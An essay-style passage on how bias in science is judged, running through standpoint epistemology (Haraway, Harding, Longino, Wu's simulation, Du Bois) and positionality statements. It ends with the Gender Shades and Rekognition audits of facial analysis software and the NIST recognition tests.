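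Stewart-Williams, Wong and colleagues (2022), in *People react more positively to female- than to male-favoring sex differences*, gave 303 people an invented news article reporting that one sex draws better or lies less. Both men and women reacted more positively when the article favored women, by more than half a standard deviation (d = 0.58), and found the result more plausible. Participants had predicted that the average man and woman would each prefer findings that flattered their own sex. In fact, men on average preferred findings that flattered women, and women favored their own sex less than participants had predicted.

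Listeners who discount a report on sexism because of the speaker's sex may therefore overestimate how much a person's sex shapes their conclusions. However, a male reader has less to lose from a finding that women draw well than from evidence that his department should have hired someone else.

### Who is the partisan now?

Ceci and Williams argue that people who question claims of bias against women are now the ones treated as partisans in this field. They call the problem "organized dogmatism", a play on "organized skepticism", the sociologist Robert Merton's term for scientists' duty to test one another's claims. They say prestigious journals keep publishing the claim that universities prefer to hire men, citing small, old studies for it and neglecting larger, recent ones. They add that 248 American professors they surveyed overestimated the bias in every area the survey covered.

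Of 40 gender researchers contacted by email, 21 replied, and 18 of those described threats or harassment over findings that went against the usual view. One said a professor had hinted that her children would get a hard time in class. Another reported complaints to a university equity office, and a third had heard people mock her work.

Ceci and Williams call their survey informal and unscientific. They chose whom to ask, and people with a grievance are more likely to answer. But even if none of the 19 who didn't reply had ever had any trouble, 18 of the 40 would still have had some, which is a lot. The survey's larger gap is that it left out researchers who do find bias against women. Those researchers also meet hostility. Readers online called the 2012 study "JUNK science", according to The Conversation, and in 2025 the US government ended grants on subjects like theirs. Each camp may well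 seem partisan to a different audience.

In 2021 the philosophers Anna Leuschner and Manuela Fernández Pinto argued that Ceci and Williams had drawn conclusions their data did not support and ignored objections to their methods. Leuschner and Fernández Pinto compared the effect of this work on the public to that of climate change denial. Begeny and colleagues give a reason to think that saying the bias has gone helps to sustain it, because the veterinary managers who favored the man were mainly those who believed that their profession no longer discriminated.

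By Rudner's argument, the possible harm of wrongly declaring science fair is a reason to want strong evidence first, but researchers should also consider the harm of overstating bias. Shanks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Moss-Racusin and colleagues found that reading about bias in STEM lowered women's interest in STEM relative to men's. If the bias is smaller than the reports suggest, the reports may be turning some women away. Possible harm is a reason to check a paper more carefully, but not to retract it if its evidence holds up.

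Both sides have at times overstated their evidence. In 2014 *The New York Times* ran an article by Williams and Ceci under the headline "Academic Science Isn't Sexist". Ceci told the psychologist David Miller, who was writing for *The Conversation*, that the headline was "sensationalistic". Miller also faulted Handley and colleagues for presenting evidence of bias as plentiful when it was mixed.

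### Being hired and being believed

Most of this dispute concerns whether universities judge women's CVs, grants and manuscripts fairly, but Patricia Hill Collins and Derrick Bell were mainly worried about whether people are believed when they describe how others treat their own group. A professor could gladly hire a woman as his laboratory manager and still suspect an agenda when she reports that the laboratory pays women less, perhaps doing both because he wants to seem fair.

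Collins argues that exclusion from universities keeps the disciplines from hearing Black women. If professors in biology and chemistry now prefer to hire Black and female candidates, one step in that argument is weaker in those fields. But none of the candidates in Wu and Dasgupta's experiment had written about racism, so we can't tell from the experiment how a department would treat someone who had.

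The experiment that credited an abstract about discrimination to either Karen or Brian comes closest to testing this. Readers rated the research equally highly under both names, but nobody asked them whether Karen seemed biased. They could have thought so without rating her work lower, since readers in the British experiments on me-search (research on one's own group) called the queer researcher biased but didn't expect worse work from him. Both names would also strike most Americans as white, so the experiment doesn't show whether an author's race matters.

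A better test would give professors versions of one study of discrimination, varying the author's race and gender and whether the study found discrimination, and ask separately about the quality of the work and the author's motives. It could also test whether Bell's third rule holds for gender, by comparing responses to a woman who reports that universities treat women fairly with responses to a man who reports the same. Ceci and Williams's respondents would predict that the woman gets more abuse than credit, at least from colleagues.

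## Whether a marginal position gives a better view

Crediting the same abstract to Karen or to Brian let psychologists test whether readers treated the two authors alike, but not whether a woman and a man would have written the same abstract. Some feminist philosophers think the two would often write different abstracts, because people with little power can understand some matters better than people with a lot of it. These philosophers have had to explain how that could be true without giving up on objectivity.

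### Seeing from somewhere

In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), Donna Haraway, an American historian of science who trained as a biologist, thought that feminists were stuck between two bad theories. One, held by some sociologists of science, treated scientific truth as whatever the winners of a power struggle had persuaded everyone to accept. Feminists had used this idea against hostile science, but Haraway argued that it also stopped them from saying anything reliable about the world. The other was the traditional theory that the ideal observer sees everything from nowhere in particular, which she called the "god trick".

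Donna Haraway's argument against the "god trick", the claim to see everything from nowhere, starts with eyes. Walking her dogs, she wondered how the world looks to an animal with few cells for color vision and a huge part of its brain devoted to smell. An insect's compound eye and a spy satellite's camera each give a different picture. Magazine photographs of the outer planets seem to show what an astronaut would see, but engineers reassembled them from digital signals and enhanced the colors. The photographs are still accurate about some things, and someone who knows how the engineers made them can say which. On this view, an objective observer can say where she is looking from and takes responsibility for what she reports.

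Haraway rejected relativism, the view that every perspective is as good as any other, because a relativist also claims to stand nowhere, treating all positions as equal without taking one. She thought there was good reason to trust the view "from below", because people who have been harmed by a supposedly neutral account are less likely to believe the next one. But she warned against romanticizing these people, since seeing from below takes skill even for them, and she wrote that "identity, including self-identity, does not produce science".

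The comparison with eyes explains well how a partial view can be accurate, but it explains less well why the view from below should be better. A dog and a satellite each detect things the other misses, and neither sees better overall.

### Strong objectivity

The philosopher Sandra Harding gave a more definite reason. Repeating another laboratory's experiment is a good way to catch a bias that only one of the laboratories has, but it can't catch a bias they share. For example, any number of laboratories could have repeated an experiment on male mice, again using male mice, and got the same result. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, concluded that the usual standard of objectivity is too weak rather than too strict. Her "strong objectivity" requires scientists to study themselves and their shared assumptions as critically as they study their data.

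People can't easily list assumptions that everyone around them shares, so Harding advised researchers to start from the lives of people whom the assumptions fit badly. In an example she took from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, women do most of the work of feeding, washing and nursing other people, which leaves some men free to work on abstract problems. The better the women do it, the less these men notice it as work, and the men come to see it as something women do by nature. Someone who starts from the women's daily lives will ask why this work falls to them and how the economy depends on it.

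Harding held that the lives of oppressed people supply "the scientific problems and the research agendas". She is often misread as saying that oppressed people also have the answers, which she thought might lie elsewhere, for instance in the decisions of policymakers. She also held that anyone can start research from such a life. Hegel was not a slave, yet he tried to understand slavery from the slave's side, and Harding counted John Stuart Mill and Frederick Douglass among the men who had produced feminist knowledge.

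This makes her position easier to defend but more modest, since few scientists would deny that a good question can come from anywhere. Harding's stronger point is that the choice of questions affects what scientists believe, however carefully they test their answers. The COVID-19 vaccine trials in which researchers never asked participants about their periods are an example.

### Objectivity as a property of communities

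Helen Longino, another American philosopher, doubted that examining oneself would be enough. In her book *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she discussed the chipped stones found near early human remains, which support either of two accounts of human evolution, depending on what the archaeologist already believes. Someone who assumes that hunting by men drove human evolution takes them for hunting tools, while someone who assumes that gathering by women drove it sees tools for digging up and preparing plants.

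Longino calls such beliefs background assumptions. They connect the data to a theory, so no one can do without them, and a researcher may not know that she has them. Other people can point them out, but only if they don't share them. Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, therefore treats objectivity as something communities have to a greater or lesser degree, and names four conditions for it:

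- **Forums:** the community has public places for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
- **Uptake:** its beliefs change over time in response to criticism.
- **Standards:** critics and defenders appeal to publicly recognized standards, which are themselves open to criticism.
- **Equality of authority:** nobody wins by rank or money, or by excluding people who disagree.

The last condition means that a field with no women can be less objective even if every man in it is fair-minded, since the men may share an assumption that a woman would have questioned. It doesn't require physicists to give people without training in physics an equal say about quarks.

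Jeong (2024), in *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage*, distinguishes two reasons philosophers give for bringing marginalized people into science. One is that they differ from the people already there, and the other is that their position lets them see more. Unlike Harding's argument, Longino's needs only the first reason, so it would be just as good if the newcomers were wrong as often as everyone else, provided they were wrong about different things.

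Longino wrote that scientific communities should cultivate dissent, which would seem to oblige them to cultivate racist and sexist scientists, since they dissent too. Most of her defenders answer that such scientists fail the uptake condition because they have ignored criticism of their work, so nobody has to keep listening to them. Hicks, in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, finds this answer inadequate. Researchers who attribute racial inequality to genes say that their opponents are the ones refusing to engage, and settling who is right would take a long technical argument. Hicks adds that the answer gives the wrong reason, because people object to Nazi scientists for being Nazis and would still object if those scientists responded to every criticism.

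Hicks proposes excluding racist and sexist research from science on moral grounds, and accepts that this means giving up neutrality about values. The difficulty is who decides what to exclude. In 2025, American officials canceled research on gender identity partly because they thought it rested on a harmful ideology. Hicks would say that the officials had the wrong values and that scientists should argue for the right ones. This position is consistent, but it does not protect scientists from officials who disagree.

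### A standpoint as an achievement

Standpoint theorists make three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that knowledge is situated, meaning that social position affects what a person is likely to notice and understand. The second is that some disadvantaged positions give people an advantage in knowing about certain things. The third is that people have to achieve a standpoint, usually together and by thinking critically about their experience.

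Someone could accept that knowledge is situated but deny that a marginal position gives a better view, since a landlord and a tenant might each see half of the truth about a building. In 1983 the political theorist Nancy Hartsock argued that it does give a better view, adapting Marx's idea that workers were better placed than owners to understand capitalism. She gave women's household work the role that factory work had for Marx.

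Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, points out that standpoint theorists don't give every member of an oppressed group an automatic advantage, though critics often assume they do. Tilton adds that a theory of automatic advantage could not explain why some oppressed people sincerely believe the ideas that justify their treatment. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, likewise distinguishes any advantage of a social location from the advantage of an achieved standpoint.

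The history of the term "sexual harassment" shows what achieving a standpoint can involve. In the mid-1970s Carmita Wood left an administrative job at Cornell University because a professor kept groping her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had no accepted name for what had happened, so she gave "personal reasons", and her claim failed. Women who met to discuss her case found that nearly all of them had a similar story, and they chose the term while planning a public meeting. Each woman had known what happened to her, but they learned that it was a pattern only by comparing their stories. A man who had listened to all of them could have learned it too.

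### A model in which being ignored helps

In *Epistemic advantage on the margin*, the philosopher Jingyi Wu (2022) described how marginalized people could end up with more accurate beliefs even if their experience taught them nothing special. She started from the observation that powerful people often ignore what others tell them. One woman in a study of American law professors counted more than ten occasions when her colleagues passed over her suggestion and then praised a man for repeating it. People with less power can't safely ignore the powerful in the same way.

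Wu simulated communities of 3 to 18 people who all have to choose repeatedly between two options. These could be two drugs:

1. Everyone knows that the old drug works half of the time. The new one is either slightly better or slightly worse, and in fact it is better. It might cure 60 percent of patients when people think it could be either 60 or 40.
2. Each person starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better. Those above 50 percent try the new drug, and the others use the old one.
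3. People share their results and update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Someone who is 70 percent sure and sees the new drug cure one patient becomes 78 percent sure.
4. They repeat this until their beliefs settle.

Nobody learns anything from using the old drug, because everyone already knows how well it works. If everyone's confidence that the new drug is better falls to 50 percent or lower, nobody tries it again, and the community never finds out that it was better.

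Wu then divided the people in her simulation into two groups that differed only in whose results they used. Members of the marginalized group used everyone's results, while members of the dominant group used only their own group's. She ran each version of the simulation 10,000 times. The marginalized group reached the truth more often and sooner than the dominant group.

Suppose, for example, that the dominant group has four people and the marginalized group has two. All six are 65 percent sure that the new drug is better, and each gives it to one patient.

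| Patients cured | Everyone's belief if all listen to all | Dominant group's belief if it ignores the others | Marginalized group's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant group 2 of 4, marginalized group 0 of 2 | 45% | 65% | 45% |
| Dominant group 1 of 4, marginalized group 2 of 2 | 65% | 45% | 65% |

In the top row, the marginalized group has bad luck. If both groups considered each other's results, all six people would give up on the better drug for good. Because the dominant group ignores the bad results, it keeps testing, and the marginalized group can see its results. If the drug cures three of the dominant group's next four patients, the marginalized group's belief returns to 65 percent and its members start testing again. In the bottom row, the dominant group has the bad luck. Its members stop testing and ignore the marginalized group's results, which could change their minds.

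The marginalized group can therefore recover from an unlucky start through either group's tests, while the dominant group can recover only through its own. In Wu's simulations, the marginalized group was also right more often than a community in which everyone listened to everyone, except when the question was so easy that people settled it almost at once. The dominant group was right less often than such a community, and the two groups together agreed on the truth more slowly and less often. Wu warns against reading this as a reason to ignore people, which is unjust to them and bad for the community.

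### What the model depends on

The result depends heavily on the marginalized group seeing all of the dominant group's evidence. If the dominant group kept its results to itself, the two groups would learn separately, and a smaller marginalized group might well do worse. In versions where people mostly had contact with their own group, the marginalized group still reached the truth more often, but it was slower if it had fewer contacts.

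The dominant group also has to ignore the marginalized group's results completely. When Wu made it give those results too little weight instead of none, both groups always ended up with the same belief, and the marginalized group only got there faster. The experiments on me-search mostly found this kind of partial discounting. Wu also expects that if people learned something about both options whichever one they tried, the whole community would reliably reach the truth, and the groups would differ only in speed.

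In the model, everyone's results are equally trustworthy. If the dominant group measured its patients' oxygen with a device that misreads dark skin, a marginalized group that accepted the readings would accept the error too.

In Wu's model, oppression only determines who listens to whom. In her dissertation, *Those Who Know Better* (2023), Wu shows that scientists who read everyone else's findings and publish none of their own get the same benefit. Scientists at a drug company could do this without being marginalized. The model thus connects two claims that could otherwise be true separately, that listeners believe some people less and that those people know more. It leaves open whether Hartsock was right that women learn something from their work that men don't. Kevin Zollman, responding to Wu in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, discussed how hard it is to tell when such a model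 fits a real social system.

### Whether oppression teaches anything

The philosopher Lidal Dror asked whether oppressed people's advantage in knowledge comes from oppression itself or from things that usually accompany it. A woman who wants to walk home safely has more reason than most men to learn which streets are dangerous, and more occasions to do so. But a man could gather the same evidence if he took the trouble. Dror concluded that oppressed people tend to know more about their oppression because they have more relevant experience and stronger motives to learn about it. He argued that others could in principle gain the same knowledge, except in some cases where it matters what the experience is like.

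Oppression also keeps people from knowing things. In an interview, the political scientist Yascha Mounk objected that an oppressed group may be shut out of the schools and meetings where people learn how a society works. His guest, Fraser, replied that scholars in the field are acutely aware of these harms, and that versions of the theory that overlook them are hard to find in academic work.

An optimistic version of the idea that a marginal position gives a better view appears in the habit of deferring to whoever in the room belongs to the group under discussion. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò criticized this habit in a 2020 essay. He is Black, and white colleagues had sometimes deferred to him on racial matters although he grew up with educational advantages that most Black Americans lack. Universities and newsrooms select people, usually for their schooling and connections, so colleagues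 who defer to a member of an oppressed group there can feel that they have listened to the oppressed without hearing from anyone who is poor or in prison. Táíwò also wrote that "oppression is not a prep school", because he doubted that suffering makes people wise.

He preferred the example of Flint, Michigan. After the city changed its water supply in 2014, residents complained of brown, foul-smelling water, and officials told them it was safe. The residents found engineers at Virginia Tech who could test for lead, instead of asking anyone to defer to them. Samples they collected from about 250 homes showed a serious lead problem, and the city changed its supply back. The residents were the first to know that something was wrong with the water, but they needed laboratory tests to show what it was.

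The blog post *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* similarly defends seeking out evidence from oppressed people rather than fully deferring to them, though it leaves open that there may be moral reasons for something closer to deference. It adds that a person's social position can still be a clue to what she knows when we have no better evidence. Someone choosing whom to interview about police stops might sensibly begin with young Black men, then judge what they say by its details and by how well their accounts agree.

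### If everyone is partial, what is wrong with bias?

In 1993 the philosopher Louise Antony described what she called the bias paradox. Feminists criticized male scientists for being biased, but many of them also argued that nobody can be impartial. If that is true, being partial can't be what was wrong with the men.

Antony's solution was to stop treating bias as bad in itself. A child learning to speak hears a limited and messy sample of sentences, and could never work out the grammar unless her mind favored some possibilities over others. That bias is good because it leads her to the right answer. Antony would judge other biases the same way, by whether they lead toward the truth or away from it.

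Harding gives a similar answer when she says that values that advance democracy have produced less distorted beliefs than other values have. Testing this historical claim requires a way to recognize distorted beliefs without relying on the values in question. Sometimes this is possible, since anyone can compare how much male and female mice vary, whatever they think of feminism. In other cases the values are part of the question, as when economists decide whether a nation's output should include housework. A value that helps in one study may also mislead in another. The readers who cared most about gender equality thought more highly of evidence that employers favor men, which would help them judge correctly when employers do favor men but mislead them otherwise.

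The political theorist Susan Hekman raised a related objection in 1997 in *Signs*, a leading feminist journal. If there are many women's standpoints, she asked, why prefer one as the truer account, and what is left of "the" feminist standpoint? She proposed treating the feminist standpoint as what the sociologist Max Weber called an ideal type, a deliberately simplified picture that a scholar builds for a purpose and does not present as the whole truth.

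Hartsock, Harding, Smith and Collins all replied in the same issue. Hartsock denied that she had given all women a single nature. Collins answered that a standpoint belongs to a group with a shared place in a hierarchy, so it can survive disagreement among individuals. This explains why groups matter, but a group with a shared place in a hierarchy can also share a mistake. Smith said that she had meant to offer a method of inquiry that begins with people's everyday lives, not a theory of who is right. Her reply answers Hekman's objection but gives up any general claim that the view from below is more accurate.

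Susan Haack, who denied that standards of evidence belong to either sex, thought that when the evidence doesn't settle which theory is true, honest inquirers should say they don't know. Philosophers like Longino point out that this happens often, and conclude that values must help to settle the question. Haack objected that wanting a theory to be true, even for a good cause, is no evidence for it. Longino could answer that scientists often don't notice that the evidence leaves a question open, because they all share an assumption that seems to settle it. That is a good reason to look for critics, but it doesn't show that anyone should accept a theory for its politics.

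### Du Bois's reason to keep values out

The young W. E. B. Du Bois, a Black scholar trying to get a hearing, defended the value-free ideal, which many writers treat as a protection for people who already have authority. *Du Bois' Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (Bright 2017) reconstructs his argument, which depends on separating two aims of science. The "mediate" aim, the reason a society pays for science, is to guide reform. The "immediate" aim, the one a scientist should have in mind while working, is only to discover the truth. Du Bois wrote in 1898 that scientists who made reform their immediate aim would tend to defeat both aims.

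He thought they would lose the public's trust. He expected both White and Black Southerners to suspect that any study of Black life hid a scheme, such as sending Black Americans to Africa, and so not to cooperate with the research or act on its results.

Bright finds a further reason in Du Bois's later work. A scientist who softens a finding because she fears its effects makes a political choice for everyone else. Du Bois thought democracies choose well when many people pool what they know from their own lives, and he wanted those people to have all the evidence. He defended votes for women by arguing that "no man can know women's wants as well as women themselves". His view of politics was therefore close to standpoint theory, even though he wanted scientists to keep their own values out of their conclusions.

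Rudner answered that a scientist who only reports how strong the evidence is still has to decide when she is sure enough of that assessment. Bright replies on Du Bois's behalf that people can aim at an ideal they never fully reach, as they do with honesty.

Du Bois applied the same standard to Black and white historians. In *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), he attacked white historians who had distorted the years after the Civil War to flatter the nation. He sympathized with the Black historians who answered them, but wrote that they suffered from "natural partisanship".

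Du Bois came to regret part of the ideal of scientific detachment. He recalled that some problems "shrieked" for action before anyone could study them properly, and he compared himself to an engineer who has to build a bridge before testing the materials. In 1899 a mob in Georgia lynched a Black farmworker, Sam Hose, and Du Bois heard that a shop was displaying the dead man's knuckles. He later wrote that nobody could remain a "calm, cool, and detached scientist" while such things went on. His other reason was that hardly anyone had wanted the careful research he was offering.

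Bright accepts only part of Du Bois's argument. Later work has cast doubt on Du Bois's belief that scientists with political motives are more likely to mislead, and he didn't show that the public trusts only scientists who want nothing but the truth. Scholars whose identity already makes readers suspicious may also get the least credit for following the ideal of seeking only the truth, though they may need it most. Detachment didn't protect Du Bois's encyclopedia from Herskovits's complaint, and professing neutrality did little for the queer researcher in the British experiments.

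### Declaring one's position

Some researchers now declare their position in a positionality statement, a passage describing their race, gender, class or other social characteristics, and sometimes how these may have affected the study. These statements have long been common in anthropology and education research. In 2020, Steven Roberts and colleagues, who had found that psychology journals rarely highlighted race, recommended such statements to psychologists and included one in their own article.

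The best argument for positionality statements is that they could stop readers from treating some authors as neutral by default. If only a Black author's race seems relevant to a study of policing, requiring every author to state theirs would remind readers that white authors have a race too. Writing a statement may also make authors think about choices they would otherwise make by habit.

A list of identities is a poor substitute for what Haraway and Harding wanted, though. Readers who learn only that "the first author is a white, middle-class woman" have to guess what follows from this, and they will guess from stereotypes. A statement such as "All our interviewers were white, and we wrote the questions before we had spoken to any tenants" shows them where to look for a mistake.

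In 2023 Jukka Savolainen and colleagues made a broader case against positionality statements, arguing that authors who are blind to their own biases will be equally blind when they write about them. Research on the bias blind spot supports this. They also argued that science corrects bias through criticism by other people, so authors don't need to confess to it. Longino's view is similar, although she would add that criticism works only if the critics differ from the authors. In 2024 Jasmine Gani and Rabea Khan objected from the other political direction that the statements can let privileged scholars display their virtue while keeping their privileges.

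The burden of describing one's own social position also falls unevenly. Mark Fathi Massoud reported in 2022 that very few authors in research on law and society do it, and that women and members of ethnic minorities are the most likely to. He saw benefits in the practice and wanted more scholars to share the risk. Such a statement can force a scholar to reveal a sexuality or an illness that she has kept from her employer, a risk that a straight, healthy colleague doesn't face.

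Requiring positionality statements from everyone would ask the same of each researcher, but readers might still respond unequally. Both versions of Dr. Lohr's proposal about queer employees in effect included a short positionality statement, and less sympathetic readers still rated the homosexual researcher lower. Grant reviewers could react the same way, since a positionality statement would restore some of the information that staff at the National Institutes of Health removed from applications in their trial.

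Journals could instead ask all authors about their decisions: who chose the categories, whom the sample left out, and what result would have changed their minds. A researcher could answer those questions fully without disclosing whom she lives with.

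## The dispute over bias in facial analysis software

Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist, began studying facial analysis software after a commercial program failed on one of her projects. She was a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), working on an art installation that let people control projected patterns by moving their heads, according to MIT Media Lab. Buolamwini (2019) told a congressional committee in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* that such software did not detect her face until she put on a white mask.

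One person's trouble with one program is anecdotal evidence, since the lighting or the camera could have been at fault. In Harding's terms, it gave Buolamwini a question, and she then had to find an answer that people with other faces could check.

### Measuring errors by skin type and gender

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that label a face as male or female. The task is easy to score because it has only two answers, and random guessing would be right about half the time. The researchers acknowledged that the two labels don't fit everybody, but the companies offered no others.

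Developers usually measure accuracy on a benchmark, a set of photographs with known correct labels. In one US government benchmark, 79.6 percent of the people had lighter skin and 4.4 percent were darker-skinned women. A program could mislabel all of those women and still score above 95 percent.

Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament. The subjects face the camera in fairly steady light, which should make them easier to label than people in snapshots. A dermatologist rated their skin on a six-type scale that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker. In spring 2017 they ran the portraits through programs from Microsoft,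 IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii.

| Percent mislabeled | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 34.5 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 34.7 | 12.1 |

If the extra errors for women and for darker skin had added up, Microsoft's program would have mislabeled 7.7 percent of darker-skinned women and Face++'s only 5.9 percent. Crenshaw had found the same problem with adding up sex and race discrimination.

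The portraits from Africa were generally of lower quality than the European ones, which could have explained the gap. So Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were about as sharp as the European ones and included many people of both skin groups. Microsoft's program made no mistakes there on men or lighter women, but mislabeled 23.8 percent of darker women. The researchers did not conclude that skin color itself caused the errors, since the companies might, for example, have trained their programs on too few photographs of people with certain face shapes or hairstyles.

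### The second audit

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, about two months before publishing them with the companies' names. Computer security researchers do much the same when they find a flaw in a product. All three companies released new versions within about seven months.

In August 2018 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, then at the University of Toronto, ran the same portraits through the new versions. They also tested programs from Kairos, a small company, and Amazon, which sold its Rekognition service to police. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini 2019) reported that Amazon's program mislabeled 31.4 percent of the darker women, or about 85 of them, and none of the lighter men.

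| Percent of darker women mislabeled | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

The improvements show that the obstacle dark skin posed in photographs could be overcome. But they may overstate how much the programs improved on other photographs, because the companies knew what kind of portraits the researchers used and could have tuned their programs to them.

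### Amazon's objections

Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, answered within a day in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He objected first that the audit had tested facial analysis rather than facial recognition. Facial analysis describes a face, for instance as male or smiling. Facial recognition, which police use to look for suspects, compares faces to find out whether two photographs show the same person.

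He was right that the error rate for matching suspects can't be inferred from the error rate for guessing gender. Buolamwini and Gebru had left open whether the gaps would also appear in matching. Raji and Buolamwini invited the objection by describing the products they tested as "commercial facial recognition products". ITIF, a technology policy think tank, made the same point in *Note to Press* (2019), mostly against newspapers, while granting that some programs did worse on darker and female faces. It added that police don't use software to determine people's gender.

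According to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, Buolamwini answered that police can use gender to narrow a search, and that every system that analyzes faces should be tested for bias. Her answer is a good reason to test Rekognition's matching, but it doesn't show what the test would find.

Wood's second objection concerned the confidence score that Rekognition gives each answer. Customers can ignore answers that score below a threshold they choose. Suppose a program labels 100 women and gets 31 wrong. If only 50 of its answers score at least 99 percent, and 2 of those are wrong, counting only those answers lowers the error rate from 31 percent to 4 percent but leaves the other 50 women without an answer.

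This objection had the most technical merit. Raji and Buolamwini had counted whichever label the program rated more likely, however low its confidence. When IBM ran its own version of the test and counted only answers above 99 percent confidence, it reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker women, compared with 17.0 percent in the audit. The researchers later agreed that audits should take confidence into account. But a strict threshold can also hide a gap. In the 2017 test, IBM's program had near-total confidence in its labels for nearly all the lighter faces and much less for many of the darker women, so such a threshold would have left more of the darker women unlabeled. A fair report would give both the error rate and the share of people in each group left unlabeled.

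Thresholds also protect people only if customers set them. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Rekognition to search mugshots, told a reporter, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." It later stressed that it treated matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions.

Amazon had also updated Rekognition in November 2018, three months after the audit and two months before its publication, so Wood could fairly say that the results didn't describe the newest version. The audit had tested the version customers were buying the previous summer, and Buolamwini asked how many had since switched.

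Wood also wrote that Amazon had been unable to reproduce the results. Its staff had tested the new version on 12,000 photographs, showing 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant differences in accuracy. An error rate of 31 percent among 1,000 African American women would have meant 310 mistakes, which Amazon could hardly have overlooked, so its test must have differed from the audit in some important way. Amazon used a newer version, different photographs and apparently a high threshold. It also grouped people by ethnicity rather than skin tone, although African Americans have a wide range of skin tones. Its test was therefore not a failed replication, and because Amazon didn't publish the data, outsiders couldn't find out which difference mattered.

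Amazon also tested matching by comparing portraits from parliamentary websites with a million other faces. At a 99 percent threshold, it found no false matches. Wood did not report how many correct matches the threshold rejected.

Wood called the paper and the *New York Times* article about it "misleading" and put the word "tests" in quotation marks. "Misleading" was a fair description of news coverage that went straight from gender labels to police searches, but Wood didn't show that any of the audit's numbers was wrong. A test by someone with no product to sell would have been the quickest way to settle the argument. In *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing*, Buolamwini (2019) asked Amazon to submit its programs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. Wood said that Amazon welcomed working with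 NIST but that nobody could download Rekognition to test it outside Amazon's own cloud.

### Other researchers and the government's tests

In April 2019, 26 researchers published an open letter defending the audit and asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Schooled on AI Facial Technology By Turing Award Winner*. The signatories were not all disinterested. Some worked for Amazon's competitors Google and Microsoft, and VentureBeat noted that Gebru, co-author of the first audit, had signed too. (She was by then at Google, which she left in 2020 after a dispute over a different paper.)

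The researchers who called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition made arguments that can be checked whatever their motives. They pointed out that developers can train facial analysis programs on data collected for facial recognition, so bias in one is "cause for concern" in the other. They also said that IBM and Microsoft had obtained results comparable to the audit's by following its published method, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*. Neither argument includes an error rate for police searches, and the call to stop sales also depended on the judgment that no law yet prevented police misuse.

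The same year, Buolamwini told Congress about a government-backed study of matching by 11 commercial recognition systems, in which skin reflectance affected accuracy more than any other factor the researchers examined. In December, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) presented NIST's much larger test of nearly 200 programs on more than 18 million photographs.

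The NIST team distinguished between false negatives, where a program fails to match two photographs of the same person, and false positives, where it matches photographs of two different people. A false positive can send police to the wrong house. False negative rates often differed between groups by less than a factor of three, while false positive rates often differed by factors of 10 to more than 100, according to Explore AI Ethics (2019). When programs searched an FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots, Black women had the highest rate of false positives. But Price (2019) noted in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* that this was not true of every program, and that the fairest were also among the most accurate. Rekognition was not among the programs tested.

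The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, interpreted the same data more favorably, pointing out that only four of 116 programs had false match rates above 1 percent for any group in the mugshot photographs. Both interpretations can be right. If a program wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 pairs of white men and 1 in 1,000 pairs of Black women, the rates differ by a factor of 100, but both are far below 1 percent. A rate of 1 in 1,000 is tolerable on a phone that compares a face only with its owner's, but in a search of 1.6 million mugshots it would produce about 1,600 false matches, so police need much stricter settings.

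Wood was right to distinguish facial analysis from facial recognition, but wrong if he was suggesting that the audit's results gave no reason to worry about recognition.

### Police use since 2020

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling facial recognition. Fortune (2020) reported that days later Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its software and said it hoped Congress would use the time to write rules. Amazon did not concede that its critics' tests had been right. According to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021), Amazon extended the pause until further notice.

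Amazon's pause covers only face comparison by police in criminal investigations, and its terms still allow some other uses, according to Computer Weekly. A former employee who sued Amazon in Britain alleges that the company sold facial recognition to British police despite the pause, which Amazon denies.

Other companies kept selling facial recognition software to police. By early 2025 journalists had identified at least eight Americans, most of them Black, whom police had wrongly arrested after a false match. Detroit police arrested one of them, Porcha Woodruff, for carjacking in 2023 when she was eight months pregnant.

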